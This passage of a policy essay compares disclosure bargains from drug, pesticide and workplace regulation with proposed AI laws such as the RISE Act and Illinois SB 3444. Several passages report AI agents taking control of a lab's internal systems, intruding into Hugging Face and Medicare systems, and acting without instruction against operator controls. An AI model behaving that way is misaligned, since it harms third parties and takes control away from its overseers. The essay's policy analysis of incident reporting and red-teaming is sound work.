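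When the regulator publishes its own review, the company can't choose a flattering analysis, as it could if it were required to publish an article. But this doesn't ensure that the results appear in a journal. Srivastava and Bourgeois (2021), in *Evaluation of Publication of Pediatric Drug Trials*, found that 79 of 189 pediatric trials remained unpublished after a median of 3.6 years, though not all of those trials were part of the exclusivity program.

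Any reward for AI labs should therefore depend on publication from the start. If a lab earned the reward by sending test results to a government testing center, it would have no further reason to tell businesses or researchers about them. The law could instead require the center to publish its own assessment by a deadline, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Pesticide data

Pesticide law deals with a problem AI labs would recognize. Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must give the EPA studies of the product's effects on people, wildlife and the environment. These studies are expensive, and if the EPA let later applicants rely on them for free, each company would prefer to let a competitor do the testing.

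Congress settled on the main terms in 1978. For the first 10 years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, nobody else can use the original company's studies to register a competing product without its permission. After that, a competitor can use a study without permission, but must offer to pay for it if the original company submitted it less than 15 years ago. If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets one. In an early case, arbitrators awarded the chemical company Stauffer half of its testing costs and a royalty on a competitor's sales.

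Meanwhile, the public can read the health and safety studies, so a toxicologist or a farm worker's lawyer doesn't have to wait 10 years to see them. The law does keep manufacturing processes and some other commercial details secret, and people who ask for studies must declare that they won't pass them to a multinational pesticide maker, which might use them to win approval abroad. A patent also lets people read about an invention without letting them use it, but it gives its owner control over the invention itself, while the pesticide law controls only whether a competitor can use a study to get a product approved.

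Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies, argued that these rules took its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that the company's data could be property under the Constitution. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each study:

- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that promise, the government might owe Monsanto compensation.
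- After the 1978 changes, Monsanto knew that the EPA could publish its studies and let competitors rely on them. It submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its products, so the government took nothing.
- Before October 1972, the law had promised nothing either way, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

The case matters for AI in two ways. A government that promises labs confidentiality may have to pay them if it later publishes what they submitted, so it should decide what will become public before it collects anything. The Court's reasoning about studies submitted after 1978 also depends on the company getting something in return. In 2015, the Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for their property. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2002 when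 it struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public.

Labs can mostly release models in the United States without permission, so they could argue that forcing them to publish valuable test methods is closer to the raisin and tobacco cases. Their argument would be weaker for incidents, because a company can't easily claim a property right in the fact that its agent broke into someone else's network. A voluntary disclosure bargain largely avoids the dispute, because a lab can decline terms it dislikes.

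### Making rivals pay for a lab's tests

An AI version of the pesticide rules could let a lab publish a safety test and collect payment from competitors that rely on it. Suppose a regulator requires each lab to show that its models can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. One lab spends $12 million developing a reliable test, and five competitors need one too. If the first lab had exclusive use, each competitor would have to spend as much developing its own, for a total of $72 million. If the six labs shared the cost of one test equally, each would pay $2 million, and the first lab would get back $10 million. If competitors could use the test for free, each lab would have a reason to wait for another to develop it.

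The compensation rule looks best in this example, and it lets every lab use the test immediately. Ten years of exclusive use would be far too long for AI. The right to payment should probably last a year or two, since tests soon become outdated as new models come out.

Test results are harder to reuse between AI labs than between pesticide companies. Pesticide companies selling the same active ingredient can rely on the same animal study, but AI labs have different models, and a result for one is weak evidence about another. A competitor could therefore use a lab's method but would still have to test its own model. Sharing results makes more sense for businesses that build products on another company's model. A hospital software firm could pay for the lab's test results instead of repeating the tests, as long as it hadn't retrained the model in a way that changed its behavior.

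Payment also depends on somebody requiring the test. A pesticide company pays because it can't sell its product without data. If testing is optional, a lab could save the $2 million and avoid an embarrassing result by not testing. Even if testing were required, a lab might choose a cheaper, weaker test unless the regulator checked the quality of each method.

When several labs rely on the same test, a fault in it can affect all of them. In the 1970s, US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that many pesticide makers had hired, had fabricated study data, which put numerous approvals in doubt. The exercise from Irregular was an honest mistake, but it let models from four labs reach real companies' systems. Independent researchers should be able to examine any shared test for free. To stop labs from training their models on the questions, an outside body could keep the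 exact questions secret and publish the method and a few examples.

None of this would bring out incidents, because no competitor would pay to rely on the record of another lab's failure.

### Vouchers for faster drug review

Regulators can also reward companies with faster reviews. In 2007, Congress created a voucher for companies that win approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease such as malaria. It later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for threats such as anthrax. The holder can sell the voucher or use it to get a faster FDA review for any other drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten.

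The first voucher to be sold went for $67.5 million in 2014. A year later AbbVie paid $350 million for one. Prices then fell to about $100 million as more vouchers became available, and rose to around $150 million in 2024. Four extra months of sales can be worth that much to a company with a potential best-seller.

It is less clear that the vouchers produced new drugs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development, although companies told it that vouchers were one factor in their decisions. A 2019 study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues of drugs for rare childhood diseases found no increase in the number entering clinical trials, but more of them moved from the first stage of trials to the second.

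Some vouchers rewarded work that companies had done long before. In 2014, Knight Therapeutics earned one by getting US approval for miltefosine, a drug that other countries had used for years to treat a parasitic disease. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million. An AI scheme could waste its rewards in the same way by crediting findings that a lab had already published or was about to publish.

### Faster review and procurement for labs

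Suppose a future law requires a 120-day review before a lab can release a powerful model, but cuts the review to 60 days if the lab publishes its safety test results. If a new model earns the lab $2 million a day, the 60-day credit is worth $120 million. The lab would publish a result that would cost it $50 million in lost sales and lawsuits, but would hide one that would cost it $300 million. As with DuPont and the EPA's fees, the reward is too small to get the worst findings published.

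Rewarding disclosure with faster review also creates a conflict when a lab reports a serious danger in its own model. The lab deserves credit for reporting it, but the regulator should then examine that model for longer. If the regulator does so, the lab loses the reward it was promised, and the next lab will expect the same.

As with the drug vouchers, a lab could earn credit for an honest report on a dangerous model and use it on a different one. The dangerous model would still face a full review. If labs could sell their credits, a small developer with no other model waiting for review would also have a reason to report. But the buyer would get a shorter review without having disclosed anything, and reviewers would have less time to examine what may be a more dangerous model. Credits that labs can't sell would be safer, and they should shorten the wait for a review, not the review itself.

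Governments can use their power as customers without a new licensing law. US federal agencies generally can't use a cloud service until it has passed a security review, which has often taken many months. An agency could move a lab to the front of the queue, or score its bid higher, if the lab had published the results of specified tests and any incidents from the past year. The agency would also know more about what it was buying.

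The score would have to depend on how complete the disclosure was, not how good the results were, or labs would have a reason to run only the tests they expected to pass. Buyers would find this hard to stick to, because an official choosing between a lab that reported three break-ins and one that reported none will be tempted to pick the second, even if that lab never checked its logs. To avoid this, the agency could make disclosure a condition of bidding and randomly check each bidder's logs. The condition would have little influence on a lab that earned nearly all its money from private customers.

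### Workplaces that skip routine inspections

Since 1982, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has run a program that exempts approved sites from routine inspections. To join, a site must show that it manages hazards well, involves its workers and has injury rates below the average for its industry. OSHA visits the site before approving it and returns every few years. The site must also submit a self-evaluation every year. OSHA still investigates deaths, major accidents and workers' complaints.

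OSHA has long advertised that injury rates at these sites are about half the average for their industries. That figure is weak evidence of the program's effect, because sites need a low rate to get in. The GAO reported in 2009 that OSHA had not properly assessed how well the program worked and had allowed some sites to stay in it after fatal accidents. The number of sites had roughly doubled in five years, which gave the agency more to oversee.

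Exempting a site from inspection can lead to more injuries, because inspections prevent them. California inspects some workplaces at random, and in a study published in 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no sign that the inspections had reduced employment or sales. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than most of the research on pollution disclosures. Exempting well-run sites may do less harm than exempting average ones, but only if OSHA has correctly identified which sites are well run.

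Illinois's annual audits will be the closest thing US labs have to a routine inspection. A law could let a lab with a good record of disclosure undergo a full audit only every two or three years. Some AI bills would go further and presume that a lab has complied with the law if it meets certain conditions. Skipping audits would save a large lab little money, but the lab might value having fewer outsiders look through its systems. However, fewer audits would also weaken the threat of discovery that makes labs disclose.

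An AI program should not copy OSHA's use of injury rates, which gives sites that want to stay in the program a reason not to record injuries. A lab that needed a low incident count would likewise have a reason not to record intrusions. Auditors could instead sample a lab's logs, as the hospital inspectors sampled patients, and base the exemption on the share of incidents that the lab had already found and reported. A lab could then qualify despite reporting many incidents, and a clean record would not help a lab that had missed half of its incidents. The auditors would have to keep sampling during the exemption, because a lab could otherwise stop searching its logs once it qualified.

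## The bargains proposed for AI

Drug companies had to give the FDA the results of their pediatric studies, including the failed ones, to earn six more months of exclusivity. Most of the bargains proposed for AI labs would require much less disclosure. Two would protect a lab from certain lawsuits, mainly in exchange for publishing documents about its models and safety practices. The federal officials who want to hear about actual incidents have so far offered labs little in return.

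### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors their products make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them to serve a client. The protection would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

To qualify, a developer would have to provide three things and keep them up to date:

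- a public model card, which describes the training data, the testing methods and results, and the model's limitations and safeguards
- a public model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers
- documentation that tells professionals about known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses

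The developer could redact only trade secrets in the specification that have nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. This rule is stricter than California's SB 53, and it may be too strict in one respect, because it makes no exception for details that would help an attacker. If a lab's guidance for raters listed the chemistry questions its model should refuse, the lab might have to publish the list or give up the protection.

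The bill also gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a "new and material failure mode". Suppose a lab learns on 1 March that its medical model sometimes misreads doses. If it publishes a warning by 31 March, it stays immune even from suits by patients harmed during those 30 days, unless waiting that long was reckless. If it publishes nothing and a patient is harmed in April because the doctor had no warning, the patient can sue.

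This clause makes the RISE Act the strongest of the liability proposals for getting failures published. A lab that sells to hospitals would get protection from liability for admitting a fault and would lose it by keeping quiet.

The terms still leave a lab considerable discretion. The 30-day deadline, like SB 53's, starts only when the lab discovers the fault, and the lab is the first to judge whether a failure is material. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's "industry peers", so a thin card might be enough if every other lab's card were also thin. No agency checks the documents, and a court would examine them only after somebody had been hurt and sued.

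According to the bill's findings, professionals need clear information about an AI product to judge when to use it, and courts need it to decide who is responsible for an error. That makes sense when a doctor can check the model's advice. But if the doctor reasonably relied on that advice and the developer is immune, the injured patient may have nobody to sue.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Congress had not passed it by 1 December 2025, when it was meant to take effect. None of the four main incidents of 2026 would have qualified under it, because they happened in training or testing and no professional was serving a client.

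### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, offered protection for far worse harms. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. These are harms in which a model causes or materially enables at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to contribute either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

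Ordinary carelessness would therefore not have been enough for victims to win. Oddly, the threshold also meant that a careless lab could have owed damages if its agent seriously injured 60 people, but would have owed nothing if the agent injured 100.

In return, the lab had to publish a safety protocol with a high-level summary of how it tests for critical harms, what results it considers dangerous and what safeguards it uses. When it released a model, it also had to publish a summary of the test results and what it had done about any risks. It could redact whatever was necessary to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, without explaining why. The bill did not require labs to disclose incidents or the details of their tests.

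A lab could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. This exception would have mattered most when a lab had misjudged its new model.

Many labs would have disclosed nothing new under Illinois's SB 3444, which would have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar law. California's SB 53 already makes large developers publish a safety framework and reports on their models. Documents a lab had already published in California could therefore have qualified it for Illinois's shield against claims for mass deaths.

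The bill might still have made labs behave better, because a lab had to follow its own protocol before releasing a model to qualify for the shield. A lab would lose the shield if victims could show that it had skipped a promised test. But this also gave labs a reason to promise little, since a vague protocol is easier to follow than a specific one.

OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, saying that a transparency law should not free companies from accountability. The critics had the better argument on disclosure, because publishing a summary is a small burden for a lab, while the shield would have removed the claims of the lab's victims in the cases where they had lost the most.

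The bill never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the official record of its progress, shows that the Senate repeatedly extended the committee deadline and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. In the same session, the legislature passed SB 315, which requires incident reports and independent audits. Lawmakers therefore chose a mandate, but they may have dropped the shield for reasons unrelated to how well it would work.

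### Certification and auditing

A lab's own summary is a weak basis for protection if nobody checks it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, suggested a stronger one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organizations to set safety and security standards. Labs could volunteer for certification by these organizations, which would audit them regularly. Certified labs would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over their customers' misuse of their models, unless the lab had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

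Ball was mainly concerned that courts would otherwise set safety standards one lawsuit at a time, after harm had happened. A technical organization could set them in advance and revise them as models changed.

How much such a system would reveal depends on each certifier's standards. A demanding certifier could sample a lab's logs, require reports of near misses and publish its conclusions, while a lenient one could accept a written policy. Labs choose and pay their certifier, so they may prefer the lenient one, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for the best credit rating. To address this, Ball proposed that the government oversee the certifiers and have the power to revoke the license of one that ignored violations. Officials would then need enough expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one, yet the proposal used private organizations partly for their expertise.

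The protection would also not have covered most of the incidents of 2026. It would not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because no customer had misused them. The protection fits the case of Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters better. If Anthropic had been certified and one of the contractors had used the unfiltered model to make a poison, the company would have been immune unless a court found that going eleven months without filters or logging was grossly negligent.

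The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing* is narrower, since it forgives only violations that a firm finds by auditing, discloses and corrects. Its terms are close to those of the EPA's audit policy. They reward a lab for a finding, which SB 3444 did not, and the requirement to correct the violation guards against a lab disclosing it and then continuing it.

The EPA's policy mostly led firms to disclose paperwork violations, and an AI version could do the same. It would also cover only violations of existing rules. US law has few specific safety rules for labs, and a lab cannot earn forgiveness for an intrusion that breaks none of them. The safe harbor would become more useful if states adopted more such rules, or once Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Firms in such arrangements normally disclose to a regulator, so the public would learn about a violation only if the law required the regulator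 to publish it.

### Texas's defence for companies that test

Texas already has a protection that looks like a disclosure bargain. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly prohibits developing or using AI with intent to cause specified harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

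A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from somebody else. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk. The defence does not require the company to tell anyone what it found.

This rewards a company for looking for problems, which might ease Polinsky and Shavell's worry that disclosure duties discourage testing. It does nothing to get the results released, because a company would raise the defence only after the attorney general had started to pursue the company, when the state would already suspect a violation.

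The defence is also likely to matter little for safety findings. Most of the law's prohibitions require intent, and testing seldom reveals that a lab intended a prohibited result. The Medicare intrusion would not have been a violation, because OpenAI did not build its agent to break in. Private plaintiffs can sue only under other laws, where the defence does not protect a company.

Texas's regulatory sandbox comes closer to a real exchange. It lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without complying with certain state rules. In return, the companies must send a state agency quarterly reports on how the system is performing and what they are doing about its risks. But a lab that already trains and tests its models without a license has little reason to apply.

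### What the White House discussed in November

The Trump administration wants to use liability to keep labs careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and courts have not settled whether a lab or its customer is responsible for what an agent does. In November, however, the White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed relaxing liability for companies that disclose cyberattacks. News reports conflict on whether this would include AI labs.

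The most reliable account of the AI task force's meeting on 12 November comes from Reuters, which relied on a statement from an administration spokesperson. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, talked about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Separately, the members discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, to reveal vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. On this account, the protection would go to infrastructure providers rather than AI labs.

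In other accounts, AI companies also benefit. Emergent described the relief as a 12-month limit on liability for AI companies that report incidents, officially announced on 14 November. That date was a Saturday, but the same article says the meeting was on a Thursday. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, went further, reporting that the task force had encouraged agencies not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

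A newsletter from the think tank CSIS fits Reuters' account better. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the newsletter describes relief for companies *affected* by AI-driven attacks. Agencies would give them at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. A lab could qualify if it were attacked, but this wording does not obviously protect a lab whose own agent attacked someone else.

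The accounts also differ on whether the task force adopted anything. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters described options under discussion, with no adopted rule or new legal protection. The CSIS newsletter reported that agencies were urged to show flexibility, but this would not by itself have given any company a right to flexible treatment.

The administration took a firmer step in a memo dated 7 December, which gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, citing Bloomberg). Agencies are supposed to examine their rules and propose ways to ease liability for companies that report, though the companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities. The memo could lead to a disclosure bargain, but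 a lab that reported an incident right after it was issued could not count on any particular protection.

The distinction between victims and attackers will be hard to apply to labs. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's internal systems and reached Hugging Face days later. OpenAI was a victim of the first intrusion and responsible for the second. An agency would have to decide whether one report about both intrusions deserved protection.

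A White House memo also applies only to federal agencies. It cannot stop Hugging Face or a state attorney general from suing, so it would do little for a lab that mainly feared private lawsuits. Congress could bar such suits, and some members have proposed a narrower protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Bob Latta, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith. This could help labs warn one another privately, but it would not require them to share anything.

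Federal prosecutors already offer leniency to companies that disclose their own crimes. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) added guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. An official urged companies to limit what AI agents are allowed to do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. But Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI.

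### Who would hold the reports

The government has already asked labs for much richer information than the liability bills do. In October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that it covers any significant action an agent takes without instruction that compromises its operator's controls, even if it affects no one outside the lab. It also covers near misses. Under the guidance, labs should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, look for root causes and write a report. The guidance also sets up channels for sharing information with the three agencies.

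The guidance is voluntary. Hoefer notes that such a candid account could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so a cautious lawyer could advise a lab not to take part.

The choice of agency could also deter labs. The task force asked Michael, who works for a department that buys AI, to design the process for labs to report incidents. CISA has the most experience of collecting reports from companies, but it is not on the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

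The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the best technical qualifications for the job. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But under a June executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models may enter the government's pre-release evaluations. The Commerce Department also answers to the president, whose administration promotes American AI and has threatened labs that report late. The White House could delay an embarrassing report because it wanted good news about AI, or leak it during a dispute with a lab.

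Some evidence supports this concern. In 2025, WIRED reported that NIST, which houses the center, had completed but never published a study of an exercise in which outsiders attacked AI models. People familiar with the work said staff had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, no official had to order them to suppress the study.

SB 3444 would have made this weakness matter more. A lab with a safety protocol could have qualified for the shield by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The agreement had to allow the government to release information about its evaluations of public models, but the government could have chosen not to. The lab might then have been protected from lawsuits even if nobody outside the government ever saw the test results.

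Deleting names from reports, as NASA does in aviation, would protect AI labs less, because officials could often guess which of the few frontier labs had filed one.

Labs are also unsure what they gain from dealing with the center. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes unanswered questions about what developers would get for submitting models under the June order. Companies may value early warning of a dangerous flaw or good relations with the government, but neither gives them a reason to report something the government would not otherwise find.

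### What each proposal would release

The table includes only what a lab would have to release to get the benefit, except where it says that sharing is optional.

| Proposal | Failures | Incidents | Testing methods | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Known failure modes, and new material ones within 30 days | Only if they reveal such a failure mode | General description | The public; professionals get extra documentation |
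| Illinois SB 3444 | Summary of test results | None | High-level summary | The public |
| Ball's certification | Whatever the certifier requires | Whatever the certifier requires | Whatever the certifier requires | The certifier |
| Auditing safe harbor | Violations found by an audit | Only if they violate a rule | None | Usually a regulator |
| Texas's defence | None | None | None | Nobody |
| White House memo | Optional reports of vulnerabilities | Optional reports | None | Federal agencies |
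| Latta's amendment | Optional sharing | Optional sharing | Optional sharing | Other companies |

Only the RISE Act would definitely require a lab to tell the public about particular failures, and only for products used by professionals. SB 3444 would have required policies and summaries. No proposal in the table requires labs to publish an incident as such or to describe a test in enough detail for another lab to repeat it.

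### The case for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, wants the law to move in the opposite direction. It backs bills that would make AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm their models caused even if they had been careful. Labs know more about their models than anyone else and decide when to release them. If they had to pay for the damage, they would have a strong reason to prevent it. Victims would also not have to prove carelessness with evidence that only the lab holds.

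Strict liability could also make labs more candid about incidents that have already come to light. Suppose an agent causes $50 million in damage and the victim knows which lab is responsible. Under negligence law, a frank internal review might raise the victim's chance of winning from 40 to 80 percent, so writing it would cost the lab $20 million on average. Under strict liability, the lab would owe $50 million with or without the review. Its engineers could write down what went wrong without increasing the amount owed, as long as the court did not add punitive damages.

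For an incident that nobody else knows about, the effect is the reverse. Suppose the lab has written no review and there is a 20 percent chance that the victim will trace the intrusion to it. Under negligence law, the lab would expect to pay $20 million if it disclosed the incident and $4 million if it hid it. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $50 million or $10 million, so hiding would save it $40 million instead of $16 million. To make hiding more expensive than disclosing under strict liability, a court would have to make a lab that hid an incident pay more than five times the damage.

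Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who supports strict liability, proposed in 2024 that courts also award punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm but could easily have caused a disaster. Labs would then have to take into account disasters whose damages they could never pay. But the proposal would also make it very expensive for labs to admit the incidents that other labs most need to hear about.

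Defenders of liability shields reply that strict liability punishes labs for harm they could not have prevented, including crimes by their users. They also argue that it would hurt small developers most and slow the release of useful products. For the largest disasters, the threat of liability is weaker than it looks, because a lab that caused $500 billion in damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full.

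The last point is also a problem for SB 3444. A lab that could not pay for a catastrophe anyway gains less from a shield against such claims, so the shield is a weak incentive to disclose. For smaller harms, the choice between strict liability and a shield matters much more.

### Protection for outside researchers

Some proposals for AI safe harbors would protect people outside the labs. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that labs' terms of service discouraged independent safety research, because researchers who probed a model for dangerous behavior could lose their accounts or be sued. They asked labs to promise not to sue or ban people who tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found.

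This exchange is different because the lab gives up a power over the researcher, who discloses findings responsibly in return. People injured by a model keep their claims against the lab, so the public gives up much less for the findings than it would under SB 3444.

Protecting researchers would also make a bargain with labs work better. A lab that expects outsiders to find a fault has more reason to disclose it first. But outside researchers can mostly test only released models. They could not have found the Medicare intrusion in the logs, which only OpenAI had.
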